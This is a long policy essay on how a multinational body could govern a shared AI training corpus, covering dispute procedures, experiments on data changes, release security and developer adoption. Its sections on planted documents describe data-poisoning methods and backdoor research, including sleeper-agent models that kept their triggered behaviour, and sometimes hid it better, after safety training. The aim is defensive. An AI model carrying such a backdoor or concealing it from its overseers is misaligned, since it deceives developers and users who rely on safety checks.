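The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a say over the wording of its conclusions but not over most of the text. Scientists write long reports with short summaries for policymakers. According to IPCC (2024), governments approve each summary line by line, while the authors check that every change is consistent with the full report. Governments then accept the full report as a whole rather than line by line. After that, the only substantive changes allowed to the full report are those needed to keep it consistent with the summary, and the IPCC lists these in writing. The procedures in IPCC (2013) also require authors to identify opposing views that have significant scientific support.

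This arrangement protects the evidence. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, describes in detail a 2014 fight among governments over how a summary on cutting emissions should group countries. The governments dropped figures that showed emissions by national income group, but anyone could still find them in the material behind the summary.

The summary itself often gets weaker. *The Politics of Approval* notes that the authors' checks don't always stop sentences from becoming vaguer or disappearing. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the summary approved in 2023. Most readers see only the weakened version because few read the full chapters.

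Government editing can also correct an imbalance among the authors. Fourteen countries supplied 60 percent of the summaries' authors in the last two rounds of reports, and developing countries use the approval meetings to challenge how those authors frame the problem. A government can approve a summary without agreeing with it. In 2018 the United States refused to endorse the findings of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but the IPCC still adopted the report's summary (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*).

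A similar division would suit a corpus even better. Members could negotiate a short public description of a disputed archive while the expert committee kept control of the documents. A vague description would mislead people browsing the catalogue, but a model would still train on the whole archive.

### Where the comparison fails

A corpus can include a ministry's account of a war alongside the villagers' account without certifying either, so the members don't have to settle who is right before they publish. Codex, by contrast, had to choose a single limit for each drug and type of meat, so one side had to lose. UNESCO's register also differs from a corpus, because a place on it is an honour, which makes every listing look like an endorsement.

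Including both accounts doesn't guarantee a fair result, though, because nobody can ensure that a model trained on them will keep them apart. It may merge them into an answer that neither side would recognise, or treat a well-documented killing as a matter of opinion.

The number of documents is a more practical problem. UNESCO published 64 nominations in its 2022–23 cycle, or 32 a year. If members disputed one in every million documents in a billion-document corpus, they would have 1,000 disputes, which would take 31 years at that rate. Objections should therefore concern a whole source or a general rule. A member that objects to a source could still cite particular documents from it as evidence.

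### Rules for objecting

An objection to a source should add a label and trigger a check, but it shouldn't by itself keep the source out of the corpus. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's statements of principle, members who agree on health protection but differ on other matters may decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption. A member of the governing body could likewise record its disagreement and leave the source out of models trained in its own country.

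The committee should normally put the objection in the record of origin rather than in the documents. In an archive of 40,000 documents, a 40-token warning at the top of each would add 1.6 million tokens of repeated text. A model could learn that warning better than anything in the archive, and governments would soon be negotiating its wording.

Experts from neither side of the dispute should decide whether a source is genuine and whether the objector's reasons are sound. The governing body's permanent staff shouldn't be able to overrule them. In the Korean case, according to Suh, UNESCO's staff turned down the expert subcommittee chair's offer to mediate, then encouraged the two governments to negotiate directly.

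The members themselves will sometimes have to vote on general rules, such as how to label disputed territory. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Measures Intended to Facilitate Consensus* records a compromise debated in 1999. Several delegations wanted to require a two-thirds majority at the first two meetings that considered a standard, and a simple majority after that. Under this rule, the ractopamine limits, with 51 percent support, would have failed twice and passed at the third meeting. Codex kept its simple majority, but the proposal would work well for labeling rules because it gives a minority time to bargain without letting it block a decision indefinitely. It shouldn't apply to minimum language shares, which need broad agreement to last.

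Every stage also needs a deadline, and missing it should count against whoever caused the delay. UNESCO sensibly treats a state's silence after the nominator's reply as a withdrawal of its objection. Once mediation begins, however, the objecting state benefits from every month of delay.

A losing member should get one appeal, heard by different experts and limited to errors of fact or procedure. The appeal should end before the source enters a release and developers train on it. After that, the committee should reopen the case only for new evidence, much as Codex did with zilpaterol. Nominators need the same right of appeal, or the committee could reject awkward sources without anyone checking its reasons.

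### One war archive under two procedures

Suppose countries B and D from the earlier voting example fought a war fifty years ago. A university in D nominates an archive of 40,000 documents, about 40 million tokens. It includes villagers' testimony that B's soldiers killed 3,000 civilians, along with 2,000 captured army orders, some of them to clear the villages. B says that the dead were fighters and that many of the orders are forged.

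Under a blocking procedure modelled on UNESCO's, B objects on "other grounds" and says only that it has an interest in how the archive portrays it. The two sides exchange replies and wait for a mediator. If every extension is used, it could take about 13 months for talks to begin, so at least one annual release comes out without the archive. Two years later, B offers to drop its objection if the university removes the captured orders. The university agrees because it wants the villagers to be heard.

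The corpus now has 38,000 of the documents. A model trained on them can learn that the villagers died, but the corpus no longer includes the best evidence of who gave the orders. The model might therefore reasonably describe responsibility as unclear, and developers cannot tell that anything is missing.

Under a labelling procedure, B has 60 days to list the documents it disputes, with reasons. It says 300 orders are forgeries and points out that 500 of the statements identify living witnesses. Readers from other countries then have 90 days to check. They can't establish where 40 of the orders came from, so they hold those back, and they replace the witnesses' names throughout. B has 30 days to appeal, and a new panel has 60 days to answer. If the panel misses the deadline, the first decision stands. The process takes at most 240 days, and the other 39,960 documents go into the next release.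 B's objection and the university's reply appear in the record of origin.

| | Objection blocks | Objection adds a label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons B must give | Almost none | Specific documents and grounds |
| Time to a decision | No limit | At most 240 days |
| Documents in the corpus | None, then 38,000 after a deal | 39,960 |
| What developers can see | No trace of the dispute | Both sides' statements and the number held back |
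| Main danger | Selective removal | Undetected forgeries, or B leaving |

The labelling procedure gives a much better result than the blocking procedure. B benefits too, because it gets a proper hearing for its complaints about forgery and privacy, which the blocking procedure never tests. But the readers could miss a good forgery, and several models might train on it before anyone found it. B also pays a quarter of the budget and may withdraw that money if it decides a hearing isn't enough. The founders can hold a reserve against that, but they should expect to use it at some point.

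B can also nominate records, such as its army's war diaries, and the committee should accept them if they pass the same checks. If the diaries came to 400 million tokens, B's army would supply 91 percent of the text from the two collections, and a model could easily learn the army's version better than the villagers'. To give the two collections equal weight, the committee would have to count each diary token as a tenth of a token. B would probably object to that as well, and checking whether documents are genuine wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would be about balance.

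## Testing a change and protecting each release

The members would argue less about how much weight to give a source if they knew how that weight affected models. For example, the proposed limit on state-owned outlets would cut their share of Swahili political text from 60 percent to 25 percent. Supporters might expect the limit to make models less deferential to governments, while opponents might expect it only to make the models worse at Swahili. The governing body can test these predictions before it adopts the limit by training small models with and without it.

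### How to run the test

Before any training starts, the committee should publish which answers it expects to change and how large a change would matter. If it waits, it can pick whichever result suits it. Even if the change has no real effect, testing 20 unrelated sets of questions gives a 64 percent chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level.

Staff then build two training sets that differ only in the limit. A run of 500 billion tokens is a twentieth of a 10-trillion-token corpus, so they take one document in twenty from every source. This leaves 250 million Swahili tokens, which the model sees ten times, as it would in the full run. Extra passes over other Swahili text replace the state news that the limit removes, so both models train on the same amount of Swahili. (Tice and colleagues did something similar. Filtering left them with about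 454 billion tokens, and they drew again from the remaining documents to get back to 500 billion.)

Both models need the same design, schedule and seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the documents. They also get the same post-training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the tokens used in earlier training, so staff can try a second, heavier version with little extra compute. If the effect of a change disappears under the heavier version, it probably won't matter much in a company's assistant.

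The questions should be in Swahili, in English and in a language the limit shouldn't affect, such as Indonesian. Fluent speakers should write them, since translated questions often sound odd. Tice and colleagues put each question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the options, which is a sensible minimum. Some questions should be on subjects unrelated to the limit. If answers about Indonesian marriage customs change as much as answers about Kenyan ministers, something other than the limit is probably responsible. The models should also write some answers in their own words, and raters shouldn't know which model wrote which.

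Staff then repeat the whole comparison with other seeds and publish the models, questions and scores before the members vote. They should also publish tests that find no effect, along with the smallest effect each test could have detected.

A government could misuse this procedure by trying, say, fifty selections of news articles on small models and nominating whichever one made the models most favourable to it. The committee should therefore test only proposals that come with a reason and publish every test it runs.

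### What six runs cost

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 chip at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. At the 20,000 hours that each run took Tice and colleagues, one run costs about $59,000. Two conditions with three seeds each would cost

2 × 3 × 20,000 × $2.95 = $354,000.

With 1,000 chips, the six runs would take five days, but their price is uncertain. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour per chip, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the runs would cost $329,000 or $424,000. Post-training, failed runs and fluent readers would add to that, so half a million dollars is a safer budget.

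Later tests are cheaper because every proposal for the same release can share one set of baseline models:

| Test | Runs | H100 hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change, one seed | 2 | 40,000 | $118,000 |
| One change, three seeds | 6 | 120,000 | $354,000 |
| One change, ten seeds | 20 | 400,000 | $1.18 million |
| Ten changes, three seeds, shared baseline | 33 | 660,000 | $1.95 million |

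### Why one seed isn't enough

The option in the first row of the table could produce worthless results. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed. One of its tests measures how often a model gives a sentence with a stereotype a higher probability than a paired sentence that reverses it. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

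The overall scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent, but scores on stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. A committee that trained one model with a change and one without could have measured a difference of more than 19 points even if the change had no effect.

More seeds reduce this risk. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and there are n seeds on each side, the difference between the two averages has to exceed

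d = t × s × √(2/n)

to pass the 5 percent test. Here t is about 2.8 for three seeds on each side and 2.1 for ten. With the spreads that Yahia and colleagues measured, the thresholds in percentage points are:

| Stereotypes about | Spread between seeds (s) | Threshold with three seeds | Threshold with ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects together | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
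| Nationality | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Physical appearance | 5.9 | 13.4 | 5.6 |

Even then, the test would miss a real effect of exactly the threshold size about half the time. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so it is reassuring that the 25-point gap they found after post-training would exceed every threshold here. But nobody has measured how much scores on their questions vary with the random seed.

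Asking more questions should also help. Judging by the scores, the section on physical appearance has only 72 sentence pairs, so the 19-point range comes from 14 pairs.

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe (a choice of sources, filters and proportions). Gender scores varied by 11.6 points across recipes, compared with 4.4 across seeds, so the data probably did affect them. For nationality, the spread across recipes was about the same as across seeds, and for physical appearance it was smaller. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size and each recipe had just one seed, but it suggests that some apparent effects of a data recipe are only noise.

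The same change can also have opposite effects in different corpora. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the overall stereotype score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. Some of this difference may also be chance, but the committee shouldn't assume that a filter tested on one release will have the same effect on a very different one.

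Shorter runs might save money. In one model, stereotypes emerged within the first 7 percent of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, so a short run is useful for screening out weak proposals. It can't replace a full run, because the late stages had the strongest influence on AI conduct in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Stereotypes were also measured only by the model's preference between two sentences, which is much simpler than an assistant's advice.

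### Changes that are too small to test this way

The Kenyan phone-in transcripts come to 70 million tokens. In the test run, they would shrink to 3.5 million, or 35 million after ten passes, which is 0.007 percent of the training text. The synthetic documents in the Tice experiment made up about 1 percent. Six runs would probably show no effect of the transcripts even if there was one, and the same is true of the war archive and nearly any other single source.

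Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a method that needs less compute. They take a saved copy of a partly trained model and the exact text it would have trained on next. They alter the documents in that text that seem relevant to a question and train the model on the result for another 150 to 500 steps, less than a thousandth of a full run. They compare this model with a copy that trained on the original text.

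In one test, researchers looked for professions that the model associated with men or women and swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This reduced the model's tendency to match pronouns to stereotypes at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A committee could use the same method on scripted news, replacing it with independent reports of the same events.

Finding the documents that matter is the difficult part. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, the models learned fewer of these facts but still did far better than a simple baseline. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was up to 44 percent of the text. They also got different results from identical runs, which they attribute to the way many chips share the work, so they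 repeated each run three to five times. They measured the effects immediately, so these may fade with further training.

If a governing body wants to use this method, its staff would need to save copies of the model during each baseline run, along with the training program's internal state and the exact order of the training text.

Another way to save money is to test several small changes at once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced the results of five earlier studies in a single training run. With six runs, the committee could include each change in a different set of three. This works only if the changes don't affect each other. The phone-in transcripts and a collection of sermons on inheritance, for example, would need separate tests. The paper's new experiments covered knowledge, mathematics and marking training data, so it is still unknown whether values can be tested the same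 way.

### How far to trust the answers

A well-run experiment is little use if its questions don't measure values, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute. Early studies gave models questionnaires made for people, such as political compass tests and opinion surveys, and found consistent patterns. Critics then showed that the results changed with the language, the order of the questions and the form of the answers.

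Other researchers responded by asking models to choose between two options many thousands of times. Mazeika and others did this with 500 possible outcomes and 23 models. They found that the models had coherent preferences, especially the larger models, and that these preferences persisted when the researchers translated or reworded the questions. They concluded that models have value systems of their own.

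Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such preferences also hold when the task changes. They asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. Sometimes they asked the question directly, and sometimes the model had to answer it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared every pair of tasks for each model and subject, and the choices differed significantly in 37 percent of 300 comparisons, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

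The task also often changed the rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as how many lives in one region it treated as equal to one life in another. Across such trade-offs, the typical rate shifted by a factor of about 2.5, but the broad order of priorities mostly stayed the same.

This weakens a claim about what one model values more than it weakens a comparison of two models. If both models answer the same question in the same setting, the setting can't explain the difference between them. But an effect of the ownership limit that appears only in bare questions might vanish when someone asks for help with an essay. Bare questions aren't a neutral baseline either, because all five models leaned more towards richer countries there than they did on average across the tasks. The committee should therefore ask its questions within several ordinary tasks, and report an effect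 as general only if it appears in most of them.

Model size causes more trouble, because the committee's test models would have 6.9 billion parameters and may be too small to show coherent preferences. Trhlik and colleagues left out models below about 8 billion parameters because earlier work found coherent preferences only above some level of ability. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until they have had a lot of training. Staff should therefore check that one baseline model can answer the Swahili questions sensibly before they pay for the other runs.

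Small models can sometimes predict accurately how large ones will perform. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also cites evidence that small-scale comparisons of training data stop being valid when other training settings change. It argues that small models alone can't show whether a result will hold for large ones, so someone has to check at a larger scale.

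The governing body could train models at three sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. For a few important changes, it could also compare models with 70 billion parameters trained on all 10 trillion tokens. Each would take about 180 times as much computing as a test run and cost roughly $11 million, and a comparison needs at least two. This is too expensive for routine use, and the result might still not hold for the strongest commercial models.

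### Planted documents

These tests cover only proposed changes, but an outsider can also change the corpus by putting text where a crawler will find it.

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting a hidden flaw in a model may take surprisingly few documents. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents written to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

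If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, a large corpus is no safer than a small one. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make a large corpus safer. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 poisoned documents would be one in four million, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including even one.

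The committee's own tests would probably also miss them, because nobody would know which phrase to try. And if staff sampled one document in twenty for the small models, only about 12 of the 250 would be included, too few to have any effect.

But gibberish is a simple flaw, and the researchers didn't know whether 250 documents would also be enough for subtler behaviour or in much larger models. The result gives no reason to think that so few documents could change a model's general view of inheritance. In a 2024 study closer to that question, Zhang and others planted text meant to change a model's claims about ordinary subjects, with no special phrase needed. The effect persisted after post-training when the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data.

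For a 10-trillion-token corpus, 0.1 percent is 10 billion tokens, twice as much as all its Swahili text, and would be hard to hide. But the relevant share may be that of the text in one language or on one subject, and 0.1 percent of the Swahili text is just 5 million tokens, or about 10,000 news articles. A determined government or company could produce that many in a week.

### Websites written for crawlers

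Somebody already seems to be trying this on a large scale. The Pravda network consists of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few readers and are awkward to use, the nonprofit suggested that their purpose might be to get text into AI systems.

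Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated them. Later that year, a study by Alyukov and others in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that four chatbots repeated false claims in 5 percent of answers and cited the network in 8 percent. Most of the citations came when there was little reliable reporting on the question. NewsGuard had picked claims the network was known to promote, which probably explains part of the difference.

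Neither study establishes that training on the articles changed a model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may have found the articles that way. An effect through training is still plausible, given what Waight and colleagues found about scripted Chinese news. At 500 tokens each, 3.6 million articles would total 1.8 billion tokens, less than 0.02 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The danger is greater in languages with little text. If 100,000 of the articles were in Swahili, they would make up 5 percent of the 1 billion tokens of Swahili political text in the earlier example.

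### Defences before a release

The record of origin lets staff trace everything from a known propaganda site, but it doesn't help them notice the site. Web addresses can also change owners. In 2023 Carlini and others pointed out that some public image datasets consisted of links, so anyone who bought a lapsed address could change what later users downloaded. The researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in some of these datasets for about $60. A shared corpus should distribute the text itself rather than links, and the record should give the date of each crawl so that staff can check whether a site has changed owners since the previous crawl.

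A delay between crawling and release gives other people time to find problems. Carlini and colleagues also noted that a false edit made to Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy could enter a dataset, even if editors removed it minutes later. If staff waited three months and crawled again, they could compare the two versions and review pages that had vanished or changed substantially. The corpus would be three months older, which matters little when developers take longer than that to train and test a model. But a patient attacker can evade this check by leaving a page up unchanged, and a hidden trigger phrase may look harmless to everyone who reads it.

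Duplicate detection is better suited to networks like Pravda, which post the same stories on many sites. Besides removing the extra copies, staff can look for groups of new sites that publish matching stories within minutes of each other. But translated or automatically rewritten copies share fewer runs of words, so the method described earlier would miss many of them. It would probably also miss planted documents that share only a short phrase.

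The governing body also has to protect the text after approving it. Someone working for a data host could alter the Swahili files on one server without the developers who download them noticing. To make such changes detectable, staff can compute a cryptographic hash of every file in a fixed release, which is a short code that changes completely if even one letter changes. They combine these codes into one for the whole release and publish it. Hosts in several countries then sign that code with private digital keys, perhaps with a rule that three out of five must sign. After downloading the release, a developer recomputes the codes and checks them against the signed one. A match proves that the text is what the governing body approved, but it doesn't rule out problems that were already in the text at approval.

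### Recalling a faulty release

Some faults will still get through. When staff find one, they should privately warn the developers who have registered their downloads, then publish a signed notice that lists the affected documents and the reason for the recall. They should then issue a corrected release under a new number. The governing body should keep the faulty version under restricted access so researchers can study what went wrong.

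Speed matters when a release has to be corrected, but LAION took about eight months to replace its image dataset LAION-5B after withdrawing it over links to child abuse material. It then published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

Governments will be tempted to use recalls to reopen old disputes. If Country B fails to keep the war archive out of a release, it might then claim that the archive has been tampered with. The expert committee should be able to suspend a source immediately for suspected tampering, illegal material or a serious breach of privacy, but the suspension should lapse after 30 days unless experts from countries outside the dispute confirm the grounds. Disagreement with a source's claims should not be grounds for suspension.

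A recall has no effect on copies that people refuse to delete or on models already trained on the text. Returning to a version of the model saved before training reached the bad documents rarely helps. If 250 documents are spread at random through a training run, the first will appear, on average, after 0.4 percent of the run, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all of it.

More training is cheaper, and it may well correct a political slant, since post-training can change a model's opinions quickly. Hidden flaws are harder to remove. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In some cases, it made the models better at hiding it.

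The governing body can at least give developers a way to check whether a model has the fault, such as the trigger phrase or a set of questions. It should share this privately at first, because publishing the phrase would let anyone set off the fault. A company that runs its own model can then block the phrase or replace the model. If it has released the weights for anyone to download, it can't fix the copies other people already have.

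## Getting developers to use the corpus

The governing body can influence only the models that developers train on its text, and only to the extent that they keep the mixture unchanged. No law requires anyone to use the corpus. A company could download a release, keep the small part it doesn't already have, and ignore everything the members negotiated about the rest.

### How much text developers already have

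Free text already exists in roughly the quantity a large model needs. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev et al., 2025) describes 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages, probably the largest multilingual collection that anyone can download. It grew out of an EU-funded academic project. The nearest rival in the paper's comparison is FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller of two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

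| | Kind | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | Open corpus | 2 trillion |
| Shared corpus in the earlier examples | Imagined corpus | 10 trillion |
| FineWeb | Open corpus | 22 trillion |
| HPLT 3.0 | Open corpus | 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | Training run | 33 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Training run | 36 trillion |

The counts are only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. HPLT 3.0 also keeps some repeated pages in English, Russian and Chinese, where its makers removed duplicates only within each crawl. Even so, a shared corpus of 10 trillion tokens would supply less than a third of the tokens for DeepSeek's larger run.

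Developers also rarely use a corpus unchanged. DeepSeek extended its own earlier collection, removed automatically generated web pages, favoured long documents such as scientific papers, and, during midtraining, added examples of AI agents at work. *ÜberWeb* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token corpus that the data company DatologyAI built entirely from public sources, mixed in proportions it chose itself. Small models trained on a sample of it did about as well across languages as strong public models that took 4 to 10 times as much computing to train. A developer that can save that much computing has good reason to remix whatever the governing body publishes.

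Developers can also avoid a shared corpus by using synthetic text. Alibaba said it had generated trillions of tokens for Qwen3, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic training recipe. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, which translation software produced from 155 million English documents. For many smaller European languages, this is now the largest open corpus. It could teach a model fluent grammar, but the opinions in it come from whoever wrote the English originals. If developers did the same for Swahili, they might feel little need for text from Kenyan phone-ins.

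Large companies also have private text, including their users' conversations, which no public body can match.

### How dilution works

Suppose the shared corpus supplies 20 percent of a developer's training data, and 1 percent of the corpus is text chosen to affect values. The share of that text in training is

t = s × v × k,

where s is the corpus's share of the data, v is the chosen text's share of the corpus, and k is the factor by which the developer raises or lowers its weight. With k at 1, t is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 percent. This is a fifth of the dose that Tice and colleagues tested. If the developer halves the text's weight, it falls to a tenth. To restore the full dose at a 20 percent share, the governing body would have to make such text 5 percent of the corpus, and members who were uneasy about 1 percent would hardly agree.

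The absolute amount of text would be larger, though. In a run of 33 trillion tokens, 0.2 percent is 66 billion, 12 times what Tice and colleagues used. It is still unknown whether the effect depends on the amount of text or its share. If it depends on the amount, dilution matters much less.

Dilution also varies by language. If a developer has 1 billion Swahili tokens and adds the corpus's 5 billion, five-sixths of its Swahili data comes from the corpus, even if the corpus supplies only a fifth of its data overall. The governing body's decisions about whose Swahili writing to include would then keep most of their effect, while its decisions about English would have very little.

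Whoever controls the last stage of training may have more influence than all of this. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens used late in training changed model behavior, and that many tokens would be only 0.0015 percent of a 33-trillion-token run.

### Better text and less legal risk

The least coercive way to win users is to offer better text than free alternatives such as HPLT 3.0. Fluent speakers checked samples of that corpus in 23 languages and found that about 70 percent of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. About half of the Japanese documents contained leftovers such as menus or cut-off text. In up to 25 languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. A governing body that paid for transcripts, court records and fluent readers could easily do better in those languages, though probably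 not in English.

Legal safety may appeal to more developers than quality does. In its policy paper on a European web data service, OpenWebSearch.EU asks for a copyright exception that would let the service redistribute web pages, protection from liability for their contents, and a clear legal basis for handling personal data. It estimates that the service would cost about €50 million a year to run if existing public computing centres host it, or about €200 million if it needs its own equipment. According to the Council of the EU, the EU's Data Union strategy includes "data labs" that would pool public and private data and replace personal details with pseudonyms. Such a lab could handle the phone-in transcripts.

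Legally safe text protects a developer only for the part of its data that comes from the corpus. If the corpus supplies 20 percent of the data and the rest is legally risky, rights-holders can still sue over the rest. The offer is therefore most useful to small developers that might use the corpus for nearly everything. Large companies may not care about the protection. OpenWebSearch.EU complains that the big foreign ones routinely break European rules and budget for the fines.

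### Conditions on public money

Governments could require developers to use the corpus in return for computing time. In July 2026 the EU offered €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each (McNeil, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). A government could give cheap access to developers that take a minimum share of their training data from the corpus or publish the mix of data they use. The data centre's operator could log which files a training run reads, which would make this condition easier to check than a developer's promise.

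However, the companies with the most users have their own chips and wouldn't need to accept the terms. The European Commission hopes that private investors will put another €20 billion into the gigafactories, and those investors won't want conditions that deter paying customers. A developer could also do its pretraining on public chips under the agreed terms, then finish training the model elsewhere.

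Asking operators to reserve only one day a year at each site for testing proposed changes might achieve more. The six-run test of one proposed change took 120,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 72 minutes at one gigafactory. The reserved days would use little of the operators' capacity and supply the compute for most of the governing body's experiments.

Government purchasing gives governments influence over companies that don't need public computing, because they all want to sell to schools, hospitals and tax offices. Governments already use it to influence model values. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. This is risky, because whoever is in office gets to interpret "neutral".

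Requiring a particular corpus would be harder to defend than requiring good results. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, buyers must specify performance rather than design where appropriate. A Kenyan ministry would do better to require good answers to questions written by Swahili speakers and let companies decide how to produce those answers. Some companies would then want the corpus to help them meet this requirement. Others would pass a test of grammar alone by training on translated English, so the questions would also have to cover Kenyan disputes.

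### Disclosure and licences

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, an outside proposal for this summary, argued that public web pages, licensed text, paid workers' writing and customers' data each need different documentation. In its July 2025 template, the European Commission asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and list the websites they scraped most.

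Disclosure would show whether a company had used the corpus, and critics could ask a company why it hadn't. The corpus's record of where its text came from could also save a developer much of the paperwork. But the template doesn't cover how much of the training text came from each source, so a developer that took 2 percent of its text from the corpus and one that took 60 percent could publish much the same summary. Disclosure is worth having because it takes little effort, but on its own it gives a company little reason to change its data.

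A licence that forbids reweighting would protect the mixture directly, and cautious company lawyers might obey it even if nobody could enforce it. But its legal basis is weak. The governing body won't own the copyright in most of the text, and some common open licences, including Wikipedia's, forbid anyone from adding restrictions when they pass the text on. European law gives the makers of a database some rights over it, but American law has no equivalent. A contract binds only those who accept it, and copies will soon appear on sites that don't require users to accept one.

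Reweighting is also hard to define. A developer could keep every proportion in the release and add 40 trillion tokens of English, which would change the balance more than most edits to those proportions. The ban would prevent useful work too, such as giving Swahili more weight for Kenyan users. A better licence would allow developers to change the mixture and include a request that they publish the proportions they used.

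### A public data trust

A bolder plan would make commercial developers get their text from one public source. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust, whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would be a national body in a country, such as the United States or Britain, where many AI companies are based, so that it would have authority over them.

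The trust would crawl the web itself, perhaps starting from Common Crawl's archive. It would also seek data that crawlers can't reach, such as what people have stored with Google and Meta. Users could choose to transfer their data, or a law could require the companies to hand it over. In a shorter article with the same title, Chan and Bradley (2023) add material from the BBC and the British Library.

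Commercial developers would get access in return for a share of their models' revenue. The money could go to the public as a "Digital Commons Dividend", to artists and others whose work AI displaces, and to the trust itself, which would depend less on the government. Chan and colleagues compare the revenue share to a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that supports musicians. They don't set a rate, but 1 percent of €5 billion in sales would cover the €50 million a year that OpenWebSearch.EU wants for its web data service.

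The trust would then have to make sure that developers used its data and nothing else. To check that a developer had used the data at all, it would plant secret pairs of prompts and answers in the text. Only a model trained on the text should respond to a planted prompt with the planted answer.

To detect other data, the trust would ask for saved copies of the model from throughout training, with a list of the documents used between each copy and the next. It would pick some of these segments, repeat the training and see whether it arrived at nearly the same model. Suppose there are 1,000 segments, the developer used forbidden text in 50 of them, and the trust repeats 20 at random. It would miss all 50 more than a third of the time. Repeating 60 would cut the risk to about 4 percent but take 6 percent of the original computing. (A developer that wanted to change the model's values could do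 it in the final segment alone, so the trust should always repeat that one.)

Finally, the trust would check that the company had released the same model the trust inspected. A company that rents computers from a provider could have that provider compare a cryptographic hash of the model's weights with the trust's record. For other companies, the trust would send unusual questions to the public model and compare its answer probabilities with those of the inspected model.

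Chan and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They don't know whether anyone can plant pairs that are hard to find, reliable and harmless to the model's performance. A developer could also add its own text to the trust's, and the trained model would still give every planted answer. Companies will be reluctant to show saved copies of their models to outsiders, and they keep updating the models after release. The trust also couldn't keep track of every small team that scrapes the web, although its main targets are large companies.

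The paper gives three reasons developers might cooperate. A law could require anyone training a commercial model on web text to get the trust's permission first. Certified companies could carry a label like the Fair Trade mark, though this would work only if enough customers cared. The trust could also offer curated text that carries less legal risk. If the law let the trust license pages whose owners have granted no licence, it could include those too.

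The political objections are as serious as the technical ones. Companies might lobby the trust or buy influence over its board, and a government that funds the trust could pressure it to hide inconvenient facts. Chan and colleagues recommend strict conflict-of-interest rules and independence like a central bank's. They also warn that synthetic text might weaken the trust's bargaining power, so they urge governments to set one up early.

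The warning looks right three years later, and the trust now has a further problem. Anyone can download HPLT 3.0 for free, and a public body can't charge much for web text that is already on thousands of hard drives. Planted answers would also suit a shared corpus badly, because its members need to search the text and trust that nobody has planted anything in it. Two parts of the plan are still worth copying. The governing body could ask for a share of revenue from companies that use text available only on its secured servers, and it could offer the retraining check to developers who want to prove that they didn't change the mixture.

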